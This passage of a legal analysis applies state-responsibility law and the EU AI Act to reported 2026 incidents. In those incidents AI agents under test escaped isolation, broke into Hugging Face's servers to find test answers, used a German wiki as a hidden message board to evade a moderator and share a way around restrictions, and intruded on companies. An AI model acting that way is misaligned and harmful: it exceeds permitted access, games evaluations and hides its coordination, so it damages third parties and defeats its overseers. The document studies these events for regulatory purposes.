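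A well-documented request can strengthen H's position, even though the articles are not a treaty and H cannot force a state to follow them. Some governments accept a duty over cyber operations only when a state actually knows of the harmful activity. A state that received H's evidence and ignored it would find it much harder to claim later that it had not known of the danger. The International Law Commission also placed a heavier burden of proof on the state of origin than on the states that complain, so in any later dispute the state of origin would have to show what it did after receiving the request.

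## Three tests on the incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were developing had reached computers belonging to other organisations. These incidents provide real facts on which to test the identification of both the state of origin and the affected states. In each incident, the state where the developer has its headquarters is easy to identify, but many other facts about location are missing.

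### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the alert of 27 June comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

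| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes its hacking tests |
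| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection |

The activity was internal testing, but the problem behaviour began in training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent each other unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to the main model. A government assessing the July test would therefore have needed the training records as well as the test plan.

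OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the United States has authority over the company and is probably a state of origin on that ground alone. It is certainly one if the test machines were in the country. OpenAI describes them as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud" without naming a country or a cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of recently added AI compute is in the United States, which makes an American location likely but does not establish where a particular test ran.

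Other states may have had a smaller part. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another to store data. If the servers for those accounts were in other countries, part of the activity took place there, which would give their governments a territorial link. But a government could hardly have known that an agent was using someone else's account on a local server, so due diligence would have required little of that government until someone told it.

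The affected states are even harder to identify. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris. The agents took credentials from its servers in four cloud regions that OpenAI does not name. If all four were in the United States, there may have been no transboundary harm. If one was in France, for example, France could claim to be an affected state, provided the harm or the risk of it was significant.

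The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. No human directed the attack, which makes it a close AI equivalent of the accidental explosion that the 2001 articles cover. But copied files and a costly clean-up are weak evidence of significant harm.

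The risk may have been much greater than the harm. The agents gained extensive access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and people worldwide download files from its site. If the agents had been able to alter those files and had done so, companies in many countries might have installed the altered versions. The definition of an affected state depends on risk, so a country that suffered no harm could still have qualified as one.

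Even identifying the headquarters state depended on OpenAI. The agents came from a developer's own test, but Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind them, even after analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. It considered both a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions. A government relying on Hugging Face's first account might have searched for a criminal customer or downloader, perhaps in the wrong country.

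### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had been almost inactive. According to Willison, who summarises the researchers' timeline, agents began posting there on 24 May 2026, and a moderator removed the spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down, but made a last series of edits on 1 and 2 July.

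Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) explains that the agents were using the wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Outside researchers discovered this in late August and shared their report with Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. It told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

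Until OpenAI confirmed the attribution, it rested on circumstantial evidence. TechSpot lists account names in OpenAI's style, visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns, and traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Azure traffic suggests that Microsoft operated at least some of the machines, but it does not identify a host state because Azure has data centres in many countries. As in the Hugging Face case, the United States is probably a state of origin because of its authority over OpenAI, and any other country where the agents ran would be one too.

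The word "German" in the headlines does not reliably identify the affected state. People also speak German in Austria and Switzerland, and a German-language site can use a server anywhere. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* identifies the web host as prowiki.org, but a ".org" address does not show which country the server is in. Germany is the obvious candidate if the server or the site's operators are there.

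Even then, Germany would struggle to show significant harm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that thousands of posts overwhelmed a small site, which was unavailable when the article was written. That was a nuisance for the moderator, whose deletions the agents tried to evade. But according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

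The messages could have led to more serious harm elsewhere. TechSpot reports that one agent posted a way around its restrictions and that another reported using it successfully 14 minutes later. If agents had then attacked a hospital in Poland, for example, Poland would have been the affected state, and the instructions might have passed through a server in Germany. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory for such acts, so Germany's duty would have depended on what its government knew. The moderator knew about the spam in early June, but a private person's knowledge does not count as the government's.

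Neither OpenAI nor the European Commission has said publicly whether the agents ran on a released model. The answer affects how the EU's reporting rules apply and what assessment a government should have made, because a developer can withdraw a hosted service but may not have told anyone about an internal test.

Axios reported on 10 September that volunteers kept finding more sites where such agents had gathered. If nobody can trace the agents on such a site to a developer, no government can say which state they came from, even if it knows where the site's server is.

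### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

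This activity is easier to classify than the agents' use of the wiki, since Anthropic itself described it as testing. The role of human decisions is less clear. If the testers asked a model to attack what they believed was a simulated target, they ordered an attack without deciding to harm a real company. This would resemble an army exercise near a border in which a shell lands on the wrong side by mistake. In the Commission's example, by contrast, a government decides to fire on its neighbour. An affected state could therefore reasonably argue that the testers' instruction did not take the harm outside the 2001 articles.

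Anthropic is also headquartered in San Francisco, so the United States is again the probable state of origin. The affected states are unknown. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* does not name the three companies or their countries, so possibly no intrusion crossed a border. Anthropic's later assessment adds that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. To identify the states affected by that incident, investigators would check the repository's download records, since the repository's location shows only where the file was stored.

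Anthropic briefed the European Commission about the incidents, but this does not prove that any victim was in Europe. A company may report to a regulator because it sells its models in that regulator's market, wherever the damage occurred.

### Who told whom

Companies sent all the notices in the table below. The dates for the European Commission come from its officials, who told Reuters that both developers had informed them before the incidents became public. In OpenAI's case, the officials presumably meant before OpenAI's own announcement, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

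| Sender | Recipient | Subject | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The maker of software its agents had exploited | A flaw in the product | By 8 July |
| Hugging Face | The public and law enforcement | The intrusion | By 16 July |
| OpenAI | European Commission | Its agents' role in the intrusion | Before its announcement of 21 July |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Its agents' role in the intrusion | 20 or 21 July |
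| Anthropic | European Commission | Intrusions into three companies | Before its announcement of 30 July |
| OpenAI | European Commission | The wiki | By 7 September |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face roughly ten days after the agents entered its servers, but only about a day after finding the connection, so most of the delay came from slow detection. The timing of the wiki report is harder to judge. In Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a spokesperson confirmed that the report had arrived but did not say when. If OpenAI sent it on the day of that confirmation, it did so 67 days after the agents' last edits. TNW adds that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything.

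The accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face and Reuters do not mention any notice from the United States to another government, though the United States could have given it privately through diplomatic channels. A company's report to a regulator cannot replace notice from the United States. Even if the European Commission passed such a report on to Germany, the United States would not have performed any duty it had to notify Germany.

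The American authorities may also have known less than the EU authorities. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. His question does not establish that it had. But a state of origin can pass on only the information it has, and US law may not have required OpenAI to provide any.

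*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident met all these conditions. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its full findings, so the evidence on deception may have changed since.

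They also note that some state laws restrict what officials may do with the information companies give them about internal use, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. The United States might therefore learn from Europe about an incident that began in California, which is the reverse of what the 2001 articles provide for.

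### What a government could have known beforehand

The law on prevention requires a state to identify the countries at risk before any harm occurs. In these cases, the investigators started with a victim or a website and worked back to the developer. Their success shows that attribution is possible when the developer checks its records and admits its part, but this is much easier than predicting where an agent will go.

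A government that began the identification at the alert of 27 June would have had two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. If it had questioned OpenAI's staff, it could have learned that agents skilled at hacking were getting around their isolation and reaching the internet. That would have justified stopping the tests, but it would not have revealed which country was in danger, because the agents started looking for solutions on Hugging Face and other outside services only in July.

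A careful assessor might still have narrowed the list. The agents wanted answers to a particular test, and OpenAI says that they inferred Hugging Face might have them. An assessor could also have listed the places likely to hold the answers. OpenAI's records contained a further warning, because they showed that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI reported this pattern only after investigating, but a government could have asked beforehand what the agents were likely to do when they met a task they could not solve.

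According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether the company should have seen the danger is now a question for an American court.

Two weeks would also have been too short for the usual six-month reply period, and perhaps even for working out whom to warn. The only precaution that could have worked in that time was to stop the tests first and identify the affected states afterwards.

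The limited harm also makes these cases a mild test. A government whose citizens had lost some files or a little-used wiki had little reason to start a dispute over state responsibility. If the agents had forced a hospital to close, the host state and the headquarters state might have disagreed about which of them should have prevented it, and each would have had a motive to withhold the facts that are missing in these cases.

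### Whether EU law covers a model under test

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to TNW, this duty applies once a provider places a model on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that it never intended to release. On a simple reading, the Act therefore did not cover the most capable model in the incident.

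MLex (2026) describes a problem with this reading: the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a test that was meant to be contained. One could argue that the agents' attack on a real company made the exercise a real-world test. A developer could answer that a test is defined by its design, and that OpenAI designed this one to keep the agents off the internet.

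Internal use provides another argument. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a longer legal memorandum by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. A developer deploys a model internally when it makes the model available only within the company. Pistillo's memorandum offers four ways in which this could bring an AI system under the Act:

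- The developer puts the system into service for its own use in the EU.
- It supplies the system for business use on the EU market, including in its own business.
- A developer based in the EU, or a foreign developer's staff there, uses the system.
- People in the EU use the system's output, even if the system runs abroad.

The main objection is that the Act refers to putting AI *systems* into service, but covers general-purpose *models* only when someone places them on the market. In reply, Pistillo relies on Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. Companies usually build a model into a larger system, with tools and permissions, before their staff use it. On his reading, the model then counts as placed on the market.

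Apollo Research accepts that testing before any deployment, internal or external, remains exempt, so its reading applies to the Hugging Face case only if OpenAI had already made the prototype available for internal use. There is some evidence that it had, because after the incident OpenAI said it had restricted the model "from research access".

The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI could invoke this exemption because it called the model a research prototype. But the company also said it runs such evaluations partly to decide on safeguards for deployment, which sounds more like product development. Apollo Research would read the exemption as excluding research aimed at a product.

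The internal-use argument also requires a link to the EU. If only staff in the United States used the prototype, most of the four routes would fail. The owner of a server in France did not, in any ordinary sense, use the commands that reached it, although someone might argue that those commands were "output" used in the EU. Even a broad reading of internal use may therefore not cover an attack on Europe by a model that stays in California.

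Part of the incident may fall under the Act for a simpler reason. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from the unreleased prototype, also took part and copied some private test data. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the exemption for testing before market placement would not apply. An incident involving only unreleased models would be much harder to bring under the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

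The European Commission has not settled the question. It told MLex that internal use, including tests of this kind, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute argued that the existing text cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment.

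The wiki exposed a different gap, in the reporting deadlines. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires companies to report a cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment within fifteen. TNW points out that an incident with no stolen data and no measurable harm has no obvious deadline, even if the model behaved in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's filing does not resolve this, because neither side has said which obligation it was meant to fulfil.

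A rule that applies once a product is placed on the market suits products that become dangerous when customers get them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was available inside the company for six months before its public release. The code of practice partly covers this period for models that a company intends to sell, because it requires providers to assess risks during development too. It does not clearly cover a model that a developer plans to keep permanently for its own use, which may be more capable than anything the developer sells. The law on transboundary harm imposes a duty of prevention whether or not a model is for sale, so a gap in the AI Act would not release a state of origin from that duty.
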